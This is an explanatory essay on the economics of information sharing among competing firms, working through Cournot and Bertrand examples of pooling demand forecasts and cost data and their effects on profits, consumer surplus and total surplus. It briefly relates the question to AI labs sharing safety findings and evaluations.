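# Information Sharing Among Competing Firms: When It Helps or Harms Firms, Consumers and Society, and What This Implies for AI Labs

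## The basic model: rival firms with private information

Competing firms often exchange information. Clarke (1983) notes in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing* that trade associations collect private data from firms and circulate it through the industry. Since the 1970s, economists have formally studied whether firms profit from pooling what they know about demand or costs, and whether this benefits or harms their customers and society.

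Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product and must decide how much to make for next season. Neither knows how strong demand will be, but each has its own forecast of the level of demand, 15 for A and 12 for B. Swapping forecasts would let both plan better, but it may not make both better off, because B will change its output once it sees A's forecast, and that changes the price at which A sells.

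### Quantities, prices and how rivals respond

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must consider what the others do, and a duopoly is an oligopoly with two sellers. The two main models of this rivalry are quantity competition and price competition. In quantity (Cournot) competition, firms choose output or capacity at the same time, and the price settles where buyers take everything on offer. This is closer to the situation of a manufacturer that must build its factory years ahead. In price (Bertrand) competition, which better describes a shop that can change its prices every morning, firms choose prices at the same time and serve the resulting demand.

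Suppose that production costs nothing and that the price equals 12 minus the combined output of A and B. If B makes q_B units, A's profit is (12 − q_A − q_B) × q_A, which is largest at

q_A = (12 − q_B) / 2.

This is A's reaction function, which gives its best output for each output B might choose. If B makes 4 units, A's best reply is also 4, and the same holds for B. When both make 4 units, neither has a reason to change, which economists call an equilibrium. The price is 4 and each firm earns 16. If B expanded to 6 units, A would cut back to 3.

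Prices usually work the other way, with a firm raising its price when its rival does. Suppose A's sales are 12 − 2p_A + p_B, so that A sells less when it raises its own price and more when B raises its price. A's best price is then (12 + p_B) / 4. If B raises its price from 4 to 8, A raises its own from 4 to 5.

Actions are strategic substitutes if a firm wants to do less when its rival does more, as with the outputs above, and strategic complements if it wants to do more, as with the prices. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's *Multimarket Oligopoly* uses this distinction to work out whether a firm's aggressive move, meaning a lower price or a higher quantity, helps or hurts the firm strategically.

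The terms are easy to confuse with substitute and complementary goods, which describe buyers and not firms. Two goods are substitutes if a price cut on one draws buyers away from the other, like rival brands of coffee, and complements if it brings the other more buyers, like printers and ink. In the linear model the two ideas fit together like this:

| Firms choose | Goods are substitutes | Goods are complements |
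|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
| Prices | Strategic complements | Strategic substitutes |

*Duopoly information equilibrium* (Vives, 1984) shows that a firm's incentive to share a demand forecast also reverses between the cases in the table.

### What each firm knows

The demand level, a, is now uncertain. The price is a minus total output, and the firms know only that a averages 12 and has a normal, bell-shaped distribution with variance m. This is their shared starting belief, or prior.

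The unknown a is a common value, because it is the same for every firm. A private value is specific to each firm, such as its own unit cost. Private values may be unrelated across firms or correlated, as when two factories have different machines but buy power from the same grid. In their survey *Information sharing in oligopoly*, Currarini and Feri also distinguish the case where each firm knows its own value exactly. A firm then learns only about its rivals from an exchange.

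A forecast is a noisy signal. Each firm observes z, which is the true a plus a random error with mean zero and variance R. The signal's precision is 1/R, so less noise means more precision. A sensible firm does not take its signal at face value, since an unusually high reading probably owes something to error. It moves only part of the way from the prior average towards the signal:

estimate of a = 12 + G × (z − 12), where G = m / (m + R).

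If the signal is perfect, R is zero and G is one, so the firm's estimate equals its signal. As the noise grows without limit, G falls to zero and the firm ignores the signal. If m = R = 1, demand is as variable as the forecasting error and G = 1/2. Firm A, whose forecast was 15, then estimates demand at 13.5, while Firm B, whose forecast was 12, still estimates it at 12.

Firm A also has to guess B's signal. If the errors in the two signals are independent, A's best guess is the same 13.5, because B's signal is equally likely to be too high or too low. So A expects B to be more optimistic than usual, but less optimistic than A.

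If the firms pool their signals, the average signal is 13.5 and its noise has variance 1/2. Each firm gives this average a weight of 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and estimates demand at 12 + 2/3 × 1.5 = 13. Pooling reduces the variance of the error in each firm's estimate from 1/2 to 1/3.

### The order of moves

Most of the theory uses the following sequence, which Sakai (2016) lays out in *Information Exchanges among Firms and Their Welfare Implications (Part Ⅱ)* for a duopoly in which only one firm observes demand.

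1. The firms commit to share or not to share.
2. They observe their signals.
3. Any firm that committed to share passes on its signal truthfully.
4. Each firm chooses its output or price.

Having firms decide whether to share before they see their signals keeps the problem manageable. If a firm decided afterwards, rivals could infer something about its signal from the decision, even from a decision not to share. The assumption that firms report truthfully is a strong one, because a firm with good news has a motive to distort it. Sakai rules out cheating and has a binding contract or a trade association carry out the agreement. *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing* (Li, 1985) uses an outside agency instead.

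Models differ in how firms exchange information. In Gal-Or's *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1985), each firm chooses whether to reveal its signal and how completely. In some models, a firm that discloses nothing still receives what the others disclose. In others, sharing is reciprocal, so only firms that contribute information receive the pooled information.

Until the section on collusion, the firms compete in step 4, each picking the action that is best for itself given what it knows and what it expects its rival to do. Clarke distinguishes agreeing on a forecast from agreeing on how much to produce, and firms may do the first without the second.

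In the example, if the firms compete on quantity and don't share information, each firm in equilibrium makes 4 units plus 0.2 units for every point by which its signal exceeds 12. Firm A therefore makes 4.6 units and firm B makes 4. A would add 0.25 units per point if B's output were fixed, but it adds less because a high signal at A suggests that B's signal is also high and that B will make more. If the firms share their signals, each makes a third of the pooled estimate of 13, or about 4.33 units.

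### Measuring who gains

Economists evaluate the result with three measures. Producer surplus is the firms' total profits. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for their purchases minus what they actually pay. For example, someone who would have paid 9 for a unit and pays 4 gains 5. Total surplus is the sum of the two. It leaves out external harm, meaning damage to people who neither sell nor buy the product, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory.

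Suppose the true demand level turns out to be 13. The two regimes then compare as follows.

| | No sharing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 4.40 | 4.33 |
| A's profit | 20.24 | 18.78 |
| B's profit | 17.60 | 18.78 |
| Producer surplus | 37.84 | 37.56 |
| Consumer surplus | 36.98 | 37.56 |
| Total surplus | 74.82 | 75.11 |

Firm A had the optimistic forecast in this season and loses by sharing it. Firm B gains, but by less than A loses. If B had drawn the 15 and A the 12, B would have lost and A gained. Because the firms must commit before they know which signal each will draw, the theory compares expected surpluses, averaged over every possible demand level and pair of signals.

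### Why sharing leaves the averages alone

One might expect better-informed firms to produce more on average, or less. In the linear model they do neither. Whatever firm A knows, its best output is

q_A = (A's estimate of a − A's estimate of q_B) / 2.

We can average both sides of the equation over all possible outcomes. A firm that updates correctly sometimes estimates a too high and sometimes too low, but its estimates average 12, however good or bad its information is. Likewise, A's estimates of B's output average to B's true average output. Average outputs must therefore satisfy the same equations as without uncertainty, q_A = (12 − q_B) / 2 and q_B = (12 − q_A) / 2. The only solution is 4 units each, so the average price is 12 − 8 = 4, with or without sharing.

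Sakai finds that average outputs are the same whether neither firm, one firm or both firms know demand. Li's version covers any number of firms, and the constant part of each firm's output rule does not depend on how much any firm reveals. The argument also applies to price competition. If A's sales are a − 2p_A + p_B, the average price is 4 and average sales are 8, whatever the firms share.

Sharing can therefore affect surplus only through the way actions vary with the unknown. With no production cost, a firm's expected profit is

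average price × average output + covariance of price and output.

The covariance measures how much the firm's price and quantity move together. It is positive if the firm tends to sell more when the price is high. In the example, the product of the averages is 4 × 4 = 16 regardless of what the firms share, so any change in expected profit comes from the covariance. Better information helps a firm expand when demand is strong, but the price rises by less if its rival expands at the same time.

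With quantity competition and identical goods, consumer surplus in the example is half the square of total output. Total output averages 8, so expected consumer surplus is 32 (half of 8 squared) plus half the variance of total output. Consumers gain from an exchange exactly when it makes total output vary more, because they gain more from an unusually large output than they lose from an equally large shortfall.

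These results assume that demand is linear and that firms' estimates are linear in their signals. Normal distributions make the estimates linear, but they also allow absurd outcomes such as negative prices. Vives (2007), in *Aggregation of information in simple market mechanisms*, notes that choosing suitable parameters can keep such outcomes unlikely. In the example without sharing, the price would have to fall about six standard deviations below its average to reach zero. Li shows that other distributions also give linear estimates, so normality is not essential.

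The objection has more force when uncertainty is large. Lagerlöf (2006), in *Insisting on a Non-Negative Price*, studies a market in which the price cannot fall below zero, and credits the economists Malueg and Tsutsui with the first example of sharing that lowers average output and total surplus in such a market. Suppose again that production costs nothing, and that the demand level is 6 or 18 with equal chance. If neither of the two firms knows which, each makes 6 units. In the weak market the price is then zero, but the firms lose nothing by overproducing, so they plan for the strong market alone. If both know the demand level, each still makes 6 units in the strong market but only 2 in the weak one. Average output per firm falls from 6 to 4. Total surplus in the weak market falls from 18 to 16, because buyers go without units that cost nothing to make. The result about averages is therefore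 reliable when uncertainty is moderate, but much less so when the market might collapse.

The question applies to AI labs because a few companies build the most capable models, compete for many of the same customers, and privately learn things that would be useful to their rivals. Sharing safety findings, incident data and capability evaluations, as some have proposed, would change what each lab knows before it decides what to build and release. Much of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on people who are not customers of any lab, and total surplus does not include harm to them.

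## Theory: sharing forecasts of demand that all firms face

In the simplest case, the firms hold different forecasts of the same demand level, as A and B do in the example. Between 1979 and 1985, economists showed that firms that set quantities and sell the same product lose by pooling such forecasts, while their customers gain. If the firms set prices instead, they want to share, but sharing hurts their customers.

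### The first answers

Sakai traces the question to a 1974 paper by Başar and Ho and to Ponssard's *The Strategic Role of Information on the Demand Function* (1979). Ponssard asked whether competitors should pay for a market survey together. Splitting the bill saves each firm money, but Ponssard found that the value of the information drops sharply as more firms share it, and this loss can outweigh the saving.

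In the quantity example, the gain to each firm from having information drops steeply as more firms have it. Suppose demand has a variance of 1, as before, and a survey reveals it exactly. If only one firm has the survey, it makes half a unit more for every point by which demand exceeds 12, which adds 0.25 to its expected profit. If two firms have it, each makes a third of a unit more and gains only 0.111. With three firms, each gains 0.063. The combined gain also falls, from 0.25 to 0.222 to 0.188, so three firms together would pay less for the survey than one firm would to have it alone. Buyers do better the more firms see it, because total output then follows demand more closely. Ponssard also found that surveys raise consumer surplus.

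A survey gives every buyer the same information. *Fulfilled Expectations Cournot Duopoly with Information Acquisition and Release* (Novshek and Sonnenschein, 1982) instead studies two firms that acquire information about demand and decide how much of it to release. According to Clarke, its main result is that the firms are indifferent between pooling all of their information and pooling none.

That result came from a shortcut Novshek and Sonnenschein used to solve the model. They assumed that each firm takes its own signal as its best guess of the other's. Firm A, with its forecast of 15, would assume that B had also drawn 15, although its best guess should be 13.5. Clarke credits Vives with showing that this assumption is consistent with the rest of the model only if the signals contain no noise. In that case both firms already know demand, so they are indifferent to sharing.

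### When firms set quantities

Clarke assumed normal distributions, which let him calculate exactly what each firm expects of the other. With equally accurate signals the calculation is short.

Let the prior variance m and the noise variance R both equal 1. Suppose B makes 4 units plus k units for every point by which its signal exceeds 12, where k is still unknown. Let x be the number of points by which A's signal exceeds 12. A then estimates demand at 12 + x/2, and also expects B's signal to be 12 + x/2, so it expects B to make 4 + kx/2. A's best output is half the difference between its estimate of demand and its estimate of B's output:

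q_A = (12 + x/2 − 4 − kx/2) / 2 = 4 + (1 − k)x/4.

Since the firms are alike, they use the same rule in equilibrium, so k = (1 − k)/4, which gives k = 0.2. Under the shortcut, each firm would produce a third of its own estimate of demand, and its output would rise by 0.167 per point. The exact answer is higher because an optimistic firm expects its rival to be less optimistic and therefore to leave it more of the market.

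When a firm chooses its most profitable output, it expects the price to equal that output. Its expected profit is therefore the average of its squared output, which is 16 plus the variance of its output. A signal has variance 2 (1 from demand and 1 from noise), so the variance of output is 0.2² × 2 = 0.08. Each firm expects to earn 16.08.

If the firms share, each sets its output at a third of the pooled estimate. The estimate moves by two thirds of a point for every point in the average signal, so each firm's output moves by 2/9 of a point. The average signal has a variance of 1.5, so the variance of each firm's output is (2/9)² × 1.5 = 0.074. Each firm expects to earn 16.074, and their joint profit is 0.012 lower than it would be without sharing.

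Consumer surplus depends on half the variance of total output. Without sharing, total output moves by 0.2 times the sum of the two signals. That sum has variance 6, because demand enters it twice, so half the variance of total output is 0.12. With sharing, both firms produce the same amount, and half the variance of their total output is 0.148. Consumers gain 0.028, more than the firms lose, so total surplus rises by 0.016.

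These changes are tiny compared with joint profits of 32, mostly because demand in the example is rarely more than two points from its average. If m and R were both 9, all three changes would be nine times as large. Comparing the firms' loss with the value of their forecasts is more informative. A private forecast adds 0.08 to a firm's profit, and sharing removes about 7% of that gain.

Clarke proved that two firms never both gain from pooling, however precise their forecasts are, and extended the result to any number of firms. A firm gains only if its forecast is much worse than its rival's, and then the rival loses. Suppose A knows demand exactly while B gives its signal a weight of 0.6. Pooling raises what information adds to B's profit from 0.052 to 0.111, and lowers what it adds to A's from 0.170 to 0.111. Joint profit rises by less than 0.001, so B could in principle pay A for its forecast.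 Clarke found that pooling raises joint profit only when there are two firms, one with a weight above 0.96 and the other with a weight above 0.57. Pooling never lowers consumer surplus or total surplus, provided that the firms keep competing.

Firms can also reveal only part of what they know, and their forecasts often rest on the same data and contain the same mistakes. Gal-Or's model allows for both, and in its only equilibrium no firm reveals anything, however closely the forecasts are correlated. Li reached the same conclusion for any number of equally well-informed firms, without assuming normal distributions.

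Li also found that sharing makes less difference as forecasts improve. In the example, cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.1 reduces the joint loss from 0.012 to 0.003. When the signals are very accurate, or there are very many firms, the price without sharing comes close to the price with it. Novshek and Sonnenschein's indifference result therefore approximately holds for firms that forecast well.

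When firms set quantities, the same results hold for an unknown cost that every firm shares, such as the price of a raw material or the cost of a hazard common to the whole industry. Sakai points out that only the difference between the demand level and the unit cost matters to these firms. The equivalence does not hold when firms set prices.

### When firms set prices

Vives studied two firms whose products differ, and compared quantity competition with price competition. To see what changes when the firms set prices, let A's sales be

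q_A = a − p_A + d × p_B,

and likewise for B. The number d measures how closely the products compete. If d is 0.5, a firm that raises its price by 1 loses one unit of sales, and its rival gains half a unit. At d = 0 the products are unrelated, and near 1 they are close substitutes. Production still costs nothing, and m = R = 1.

A's best price is half of its estimate of a plus d times its estimate of p_B. With d = 0.5, prices average 8, and so do each firm's sales. Suppose that B raises its price by k for every point in its signal. A's best price then moves by (1 + dk)/4 per point. Setting this equal to k gives

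k = 1 / (4 − d),

or 0.286 at d = 0.5. A firm's expected profit is now 64 plus the variance of its price, which is 0.286² × 2 = 0.163.

If the firms share, each sets a price equal to the pooled estimate divided by 2 − d. The price moves by 4/9 for every one-point change in the average signal, so the variance of the price is (4/9)² × 1.5 = 0.296. Each firm's profit rises by 0.133, and joint profit rises by 0.266.

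Consumers are worse off. Apart from a term that prices do not affect, consumer surplus is

(p_A² + p_B²)/2 − d × p_A × p_B − a × (p_A + p_B).

The last term matters most. It means that a high price hurts buyers most when demand is strong, which is when better-informed sellers charge more. The covariance between demand and each price rises from 0.286 to 0.444, which lowers consumer surplus by 0.317 across the two products. The other terms raise it by 0.026, so the net fall is 0.292. Sakai shows that when one firm gives its information to the other, the firms gain whatever buyers lose through this covariance. Here, though, the firms' gain is slightly smaller than the buyers' loss, and total surplus falls by 0.026.

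At d = 0.9 joint profit rises by 0.686 and consumer surplus falls by 0.626, so total surplus rises by 0.059. The reason for the change of sign is easier to see after rearranging total surplus as a constant minus half of

d × variance of (p_A − p_B) + (1 − d) × (variance of p_A + variance of p_B).

The first part is the loss from price gaps. If A charges more than B only because its forecast was higher, some buyers switch to the product they like less. Sharing removes these gaps. The second part is the loss from price swings. When prices rise with demand, they discourage some buyers from buying units that cost nothing to make, and sharing makes the swings larger. At d = 0.5, sharing reduces the loss from gaps by 0.041 but increases the loss from swings by 0.067. At d = 0.9, it reduces the loss from gaps by 0.094 and increases the loss from swings by 0.034. The two effects cancel out at a d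 of about 0.7.

### Vives's results for substitutes and complements

In Vives's model, two firms first decide how much of their private information to put into a common pool that both can see, and then compete. Each firm has a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever its rival does. If their products are substitutes, firms that set quantities do best by contributing nothing, and firms that set prices do best by contributing everything. If their products are complements, the reverse is true.

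On welfare, Vives asked whether the firms' own choice gives the higher total surplus of the two extremes, full sharing and no sharing.

- If quantity setters sell substitutes, it never does. They keep their forecasts private, and society would be better off if they shared.
- If price setters sell substitutes, they share, and this is best for society only if the products are close substitutes.
- If the goods are complements, the firms' choice is always best for society, under either kind of competition.

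The next table covers these cases for m = R = 1. For quantity setters with different products, A's price is a − q_A − g × q_B, where g is the effect of B's output on A's price divided by the effect of A's own output. g equals 1 for identical goods and is negative for complements. For price setters, d is also negative for complements. The last three columns show the changes when both firms share.

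| Firms choose | Goods | Does a firm disclose by choice? | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Identical (g = 1) | No | −0.012 | +0.028 | +0.016 |
| Quantities | Substitutes (g = 0.5) | No | +0.016 | +0.037 | +0.052 |
| Quantities | Complements (g = −0.5) | Yes | +0.266 | +0.026 | +0.292 |
| Prices | Substitutes (d = 0.5) | Yes | +0.266 | −0.292 | −0.026 |
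| Prices | Close substitutes (d = 0.9) | Yes | +0.686 | −0.626 | +0.059 |
| Prices | Complements (d = −0.5) | No | +0.016 | −0.052 | −0.037 |

Only the signs in the table, not the sizes, can be compared between the two kinds of competition, because the two models scale demand differently. In the quantity model, an extra point of demand raises the price by 1 at any given output. In the price model, it adds a unit to each firm's sales at any given prices. Average joint profit is 32 in the quantity model with identical goods, while in the price model it is 128 at d = 0.5 and 238 at d = 0.9. The larger numbers in the lower half of the table are therefore not evidence that sharing matters more when firms set prices.

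Sharing forecasts changes joint profit by the same amount for quantity setters with complements as for price setters with substitutes, because the profit formulas are identical. In both cases, a firm earns more when its rival raises the output or price it sets. The formulas for consumer surplus differ, so consumers gain in one case and lose in the other. The effect on profits is therefore not a reliable guide to the effect on consumers here.

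Vives also studied forecasts that firms keep private. A firm always gains from improving its own forecast. Society gains from these forecasts when firms set quantities and loses from them when firms set prices. In the price example with d = 0.5, total surplus would be 0.122 higher if both firms ignored their signals and charged 8 every season. Even so, Vives found that price competition yields more total surplus than quantity competition, as it does without uncertainty.

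### Better forecasts and more closely aligned actions

Pooling gives each firm a better forecast. It also gives both firms the same forecast, so their actions move together. Currarini and Feri use these two effects to explain how sharing changes profits.

One way to separate them is to consider the change in two steps. First, each firm receives a private forecast as accurate as the pooled one, with errors independent of the other firm's. Then a single common forecast of the same accuracy replaces the private ones. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, attributes this division to Vives and splits the first step further, into a firm's gain from its own better forecast and its loss when its rivals' forecasts also improve.

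For quantity setters with identical goods, better forecasts add 0.0275 to joint profit, but moving to a common forecast subtracts 0.0394, for a net loss of 0.012. For price setters with d = 0.5, better forecasts add 0.153 and moving to a common forecast adds another 0.113.

Alignment therefore turns the quantity setters' gain into a loss. When both firms expand in the same strong seasons, the price rises by less, so each has less reason to expand. With equally accurate forecasts, a firm adds 0.375 units for each point in its estimate if the forecast is private, but 0.333 if it is common. Mistakes also do more damage, because when a common forecast is too high, both firms overproduce in the same season and the price falls twice as far as it would if only one had.

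The opposite happens when firms set prices. A firm that raises its price in a strong market loses fewer customers if its rival raises its price too. It therefore responds more strongly to a shared forecast, raising its price by 0.667 for each point in its estimate instead of 0.6. If the forecast is too high, neither firm undercuts the other.

Sharing also has a different effect in the season from the first section, when A forecasts 15, B forecasts 12 and the true demand level is 13, if the firms set prices with d = 0.5. Without sharing, A charges 8.86, B charges 8, and A earns 72.1. If they share, both charge 8.67 and A earns 75.1. A gains from revealing its good news because B charges more, whereas A lost when the firms set quantities because B produced more.

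A price-setting firm gains on average from committing to share all its demand forecasts, even though it would prefer to hide bad news from its rival. When firm B raises its price by 1, firm A sells d more units, and each of them earns more in a strong season because A's own price is higher. A therefore gains more when good news makes B raise its price than it loses when bad news makes B cut it. If the firms set quantities instead, each extra unit from B lowers the price on everything A sells, and A sells most in strong seasons. Sharing forecasts would raise B's output in those seasons, when the increase reduces A's profit the most.

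Myatt and Wallace (2016), in *Information Use and Acquisition in Price-Setting Oligopolies*, find a similar pattern among price setters with several sources of information. A signal influences prices more if it is more precise, and also if the signals that different firms receive from the same source are more correlated. Price setters therefore give extra weight to information that their rivals are likely to have too.

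### Disclosing alone and sharing together

In the table above, quantity setters with moderately different products (g = 0.5) would both gain from sharing, yet neither discloses by choice. This is possible because in Vives's model a firm can receive its rival's information without contributing its own. The next table shows how much information adds to one firm's expected profit in each situation.

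| Who discloses | Quantities, identical goods | Quantities, g = 0.5 | Prices, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.080 | 0.099 | 0.163 |
| This firm only | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.222 |
| The rival only | 0.097 | 0.122 | 0.264 |
| Both firms | 0.074 | 0.107 | 0.296 |

In the middle column, if the rival keeps its forecast private, disclosing lowers the firm's figure from 0.099 to 0.080. If the rival discloses, disclosing too lowers it from 0.122 to 0.107. Each firm therefore does better by concealing, whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms conceal and get 0.099 each, though they would get 0.107 each if both disclosed.

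Quantity setters with identical goods face no such dilemma, because they are better off when both conceal. The price setters face none either, because whatever the other does, each earns more by disclosing, and both are better off when both disclose.

How different must the products be before two quantity setters gain from sharing together? Kirby restates Vives's answer in terms of v, the noise variance divided by the prior variance (R/m). Both firms gain if g is below

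2 / (1 + √(2(2 + v) / (1 + v))).

When the signals are nearly perfect, v is close to zero and the threshold is about 2/3. The threshold rises as the signals get noisier, because a firm with a poor forecast has more to gain from a second one. It is 0.73 in the example, where v = 1, and approaches 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83, when the signals are almost pure noise. Sharing therefore raises both firms' profits at any precision if g is below 2/3. Kirby finds that steeply rising production costs can also make sharing profitable, even when the firms sell identical goods.

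These thresholds weaken one of Clarke's conclusions. He argued that if all the firms in an industry pool information without paying each other, they must be colluding. That follows for quantity setters with identical goods and constant unit costs. But quantity setters with sufficiently different products would gain from pooling information even while competing, if they could enforce the agreement. Price setters selling substitutes would share information even without an agreement.

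Sharing is harder to justify for quantity setters when there are more firms. Currarini and Feri give the threshold for n firms as 2/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two firms, 1/2 for three and 1/3 for five. Each extra firm in the pool is another rival that raises output in the same seasons, so the products have to be more distinct for the benefit of better forecasts to outweigh this.

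## Theory: sharing information about a firm's own costs or demand

If firm A shows firm B its forecast of market demand, B learns something about its own sales. If A instead reveals its unit cost, and B already knows its own, B learns only how A is likely to behave.

Firms that set quantities and sell identical goods lose from pooling demand forecasts because both then expand output in the same periods of strong demand. Sharing cost information instead moves their outputs in opposite directions. When firm A's cost is low, A expands, and firm B cuts back if it learns of the low cost. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, studied two firms with private costs and found the reverse of the results for common demand. Whatever its rival does, a firm that sets quantities does best by sharing its cost, while a firm that sets prices does best by concealing it.

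### When firms set quantities

Suppose the price is 15 minus total output, and each firm's unit cost averages 3 with variance v. The two costs are independent, and each firm knows its own. Each firm produces 4 on average, as in the earlier examples, because the demand intercept minus the average unit cost is 15 − 3 = 12.

Let x_A be the number of points by which A's cost exceeds 3, and x_B the same for B. If the firms don't share, A expects B to make 4 units whatever A's own cost is. A's best output is then

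q_A = (15 − c_A − 4) / 2 = 4 − x_A/2,

where c_A is A's cost. If they share, A knows what B will do, and we can solve the two reaction functions together:

q_A = (15 − 2c_A + c_B) / 3 = 4 − (2/3)x_A + (1/3)x_B.

So if A's cost is one point lower, A makes 2/3 of a unit more and B makes 1/3 less. Without sharing, A would make 1/2 more and B would not react. Sharing therefore makes each firm's output respond more to its own cost, but total output rises by only 1/3 of a unit instead of 1/2.

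When a firm chooses its most profitable output, it expects its markup (price minus unit cost) to equal that output, so its expected profit is again 16 plus the variance of its output. Sharing raises that variance from v/4 to 4v/9 + v/9 = 5v/9. Each firm gains 11v/36, so joint profit rises by 22v/36. Consumer surplus depends on half the variance of total output. Sharing lowers this half from v/4 to v/9, so buyers lose 5v/36. Total surplus rises by 17v/36.

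The next table shows where these averages come from. Each firm's cost is 1 or 5 with equal chance, so v = 4. The last three columns show the changes when the firms share.

| Unit costs | Outputs, no sharing | Outputs, sharing | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 5 and 5 | 4.67 and 4.67 | +3.56 | −6.44 | −2.89 |
| 1 and 5 | 5 and 3 | 6 and 2 | +4.00 | 0 | +4.00 |
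| Both 5 | 3 and 3 | 3.33 and 3.33 | −1.78 | +4.22 | +2.44 |
| Average | | | +2.44 | −0.56 | +1.89 |

The firms' costs differ in half of all seasons. In those seasons, one unit of production moves from the firm that makes it for 5 to the firm that makes it for 1. The price stays at 7, so buyers are unaffected, and the industry saves 4.

Sharing affects buyers only when the two firms' costs are equal. If both have low costs, each learns that its rival's costs are low and produces less, which raises the price from 5 to 5.67. If both have high costs, each learns that its rival's costs are high and produces more, which lowers the price from 9 to 8.33. The two price changes are the same size, but buyers purchase many more units in the low-cost seasons, so on average they lose.

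Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, reached the same conclusions for firms that set quantities and face linear demand. Exchanging cost data raises the market shares of the lower-cost firms and makes total output less variable. Profits and total surplus rise, but consumer surplus falls.

### Why every firm joins

If A discloses its cost and B does not, A gains 7v/36 (0.194v) and B gains v/9 (0.111v). A gains the same amount from disclosing if B discloses too. Each firm therefore wants to disclose, and both are better off when both do, unlike quantity setters with moderately different products and a common demand, who face a prisoner's dilemma. Li extended the result to any number of firms whose information is equally accurate, and found that full disclosure is the only equilibrium. If each firm has only an estimate of its own cost, the same formulas apply, with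 v as the variance of those estimates.

Shapiro also asked which firms would form a trade association to exchange cost data. He found that an industry-wide association is the only outcome in the core, meaning the only one that no group of firms could improve on for itself by breaking away. Suppose a third firm with an independent cost joins the market in the example. A firm that stays outside gains 0.25v in profit from knowing its own cost. Two firms that share only with each other gain 0.556v each, and if all three share, each gains 0.688v. An extra member here is another rival that produces less when the others' costs are low, whereas with a common demand it was another rival that expanded in the same seasons.

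Buyers lose more as the association grows. They lose 0.139v when both firms in a two-firm market share information, and 0.281v when all three firms in a three-firm market do.

These formulas apply only if every firm keeps producing. In the example, a firm would shut down if it learned that its rival's costs were 8 points below its own. In simulations from *Empirical Framework for Cournot Oligopoly with Private Information* (2021), some producers stop once costs are known, but average output rises by 7%.

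The results also assume that firms know their own costs, but learning them may require an expensive study of a new process or plant. In *Too Much Information Sharing?* (Ganuza and Jansen, 2009), each firm first commits to share or conceal its cost, then chooses whether to pay to learn it. Knowing its cost is worth 4v/9 to a firm that will share it but only v/4 to one that will conceal it, because a rival that learns the cost is low produces less.

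With costs of 1 or 5, the study is worth 1.78 to a firm if sharing is allowed and 1 if it is banned. Suppose the study costs 1.5. If the competition authority bans sharing, neither firm pays for the study, both make 4 units every season, and consumer surplus is 32. If the authority allows sharing, both firms pay, total output varies with costs, and consumer surplus averages 32.44, so the ban would hurt the buyers it was meant to protect. If the study costs less than 1, however, the firms buy it even under a ban, and sharing still harms buyers. This argument for allowing an exchange therefore requires showing that the firms would not otherwise have the information.

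### When firms set prices

Now let A's sales be 12 − p_A + 0.5p_B, and likewise for B, with unit costs as before. Prices average 10 and markups average 7. If the firms don't share, A charges

p_A = 10 + x_A/2.

If they share, A charges

p_A = 10 + (8/15)x_A + (2/15)x_B.

At a firm's best price, its sales equal its markup, so its profit is the markup squared. Its expected profit is therefore the square of its average markup, which is 49, plus the variance of its markup. Sharing lowers that variance from 0.250v to 0.236v for each firm, which reduces the two firms' joint expected profit by 0.029v.

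To see why, suppose that only A discloses, and that its cost is again 1 or 5. When A reports a cost of 5, B expects A to charge more and raises its own price by 0.27. A then sells 0.13 more units, but its markup is only 6, so it gains about 0.80. When A reports a cost of 1, B cuts its price by 0.27, and A loses 0.13 units on which it would have earned 8 each, or 1.07. The losses exceed the gains because B raises its price when extra sales are worth least to A. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) gives the same reason for firms' reluctance to reveal high and low costs truthfully.

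If only A discloses, it loses 0.032v, even after adjusting its price, and B gains 0.018v. Each firm therefore prefers to conceal its information whether or not the other discloses, and both are better off when both conceal.

Currarini and Feri state a general rule that seems to contradict this, but it does not cover price setters with private costs. The rule is that a firm always gains when its rivals learn more about its profit function. It holds for a profit formula in which a firm's unknown multiplies only its own action. A price setter's total production cost is its unit cost times its sales, and its sales depend on its rival's price. The formula in their survey omits this link between a firm's cost and its rival's price.

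Buyers also lose 0.019v. Sharing makes each price vary more, which is worth 0.052v to buyers because they can buy more of a product when it is cheap. But the two prices also start to move together, which costs buyers 0.071v because they gain less from switching between the products.

Total surplus falls by 0.048v. Suppose A's cost is 1 and B's is 5. Without sharing, A charges 9 and B charges 11. With sharing, they charge 9.20 and 10.80, because A knows that its rival's cost is high and B knows that its rival's is low. The smaller price gap moves 0.3 units of sales from the lower-cost firm to the higher-cost one, whereas in the quantity example sharing moved production to the lower-cost firm. The narrower gap subtracts 0.083v from total surplus. Sharing also makes prices follow costs more closely when both costs are high or both are low, which adds back 0.035v.

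Sharing harms price setters only slightly, reducing the profit a firm gains from knowing its own cost by about 6%. For the quantity setters, sharing more than doubles that gain.

Price setters can gain from exchanging cost data if their products are close substitutes and their costs are highly correlated. With d again measuring how closely the products compete, and ρ (rho) for the correlation between the costs, Sakai gives the condition as

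d × ρ > (4 − 3d²) / (2(2 − d²)).

When d = 0.5, sharing cost data does not raise price setters' joint profit at any correlation. When d = 0.9, it raises joint profit only if the correlation exceeds 0.73. With d still at 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, sharing raises joint profit by only 0.005v and lowers consumer surplus by 0.074v. Total surplus falls in every case, so an agreement among price setters to exchange cost data suggests that everyone else will be worse off.

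### When each firm has its own demand

Firms may also have private information about demand for their own products, such as how many customers are waiting for the next version. For firms that set quantities, this is again equivalent to private information about costs. Sakai finds that sharing raises profits and total surplus but lowers consumer surplus, whether the goods are substitutes or complements.

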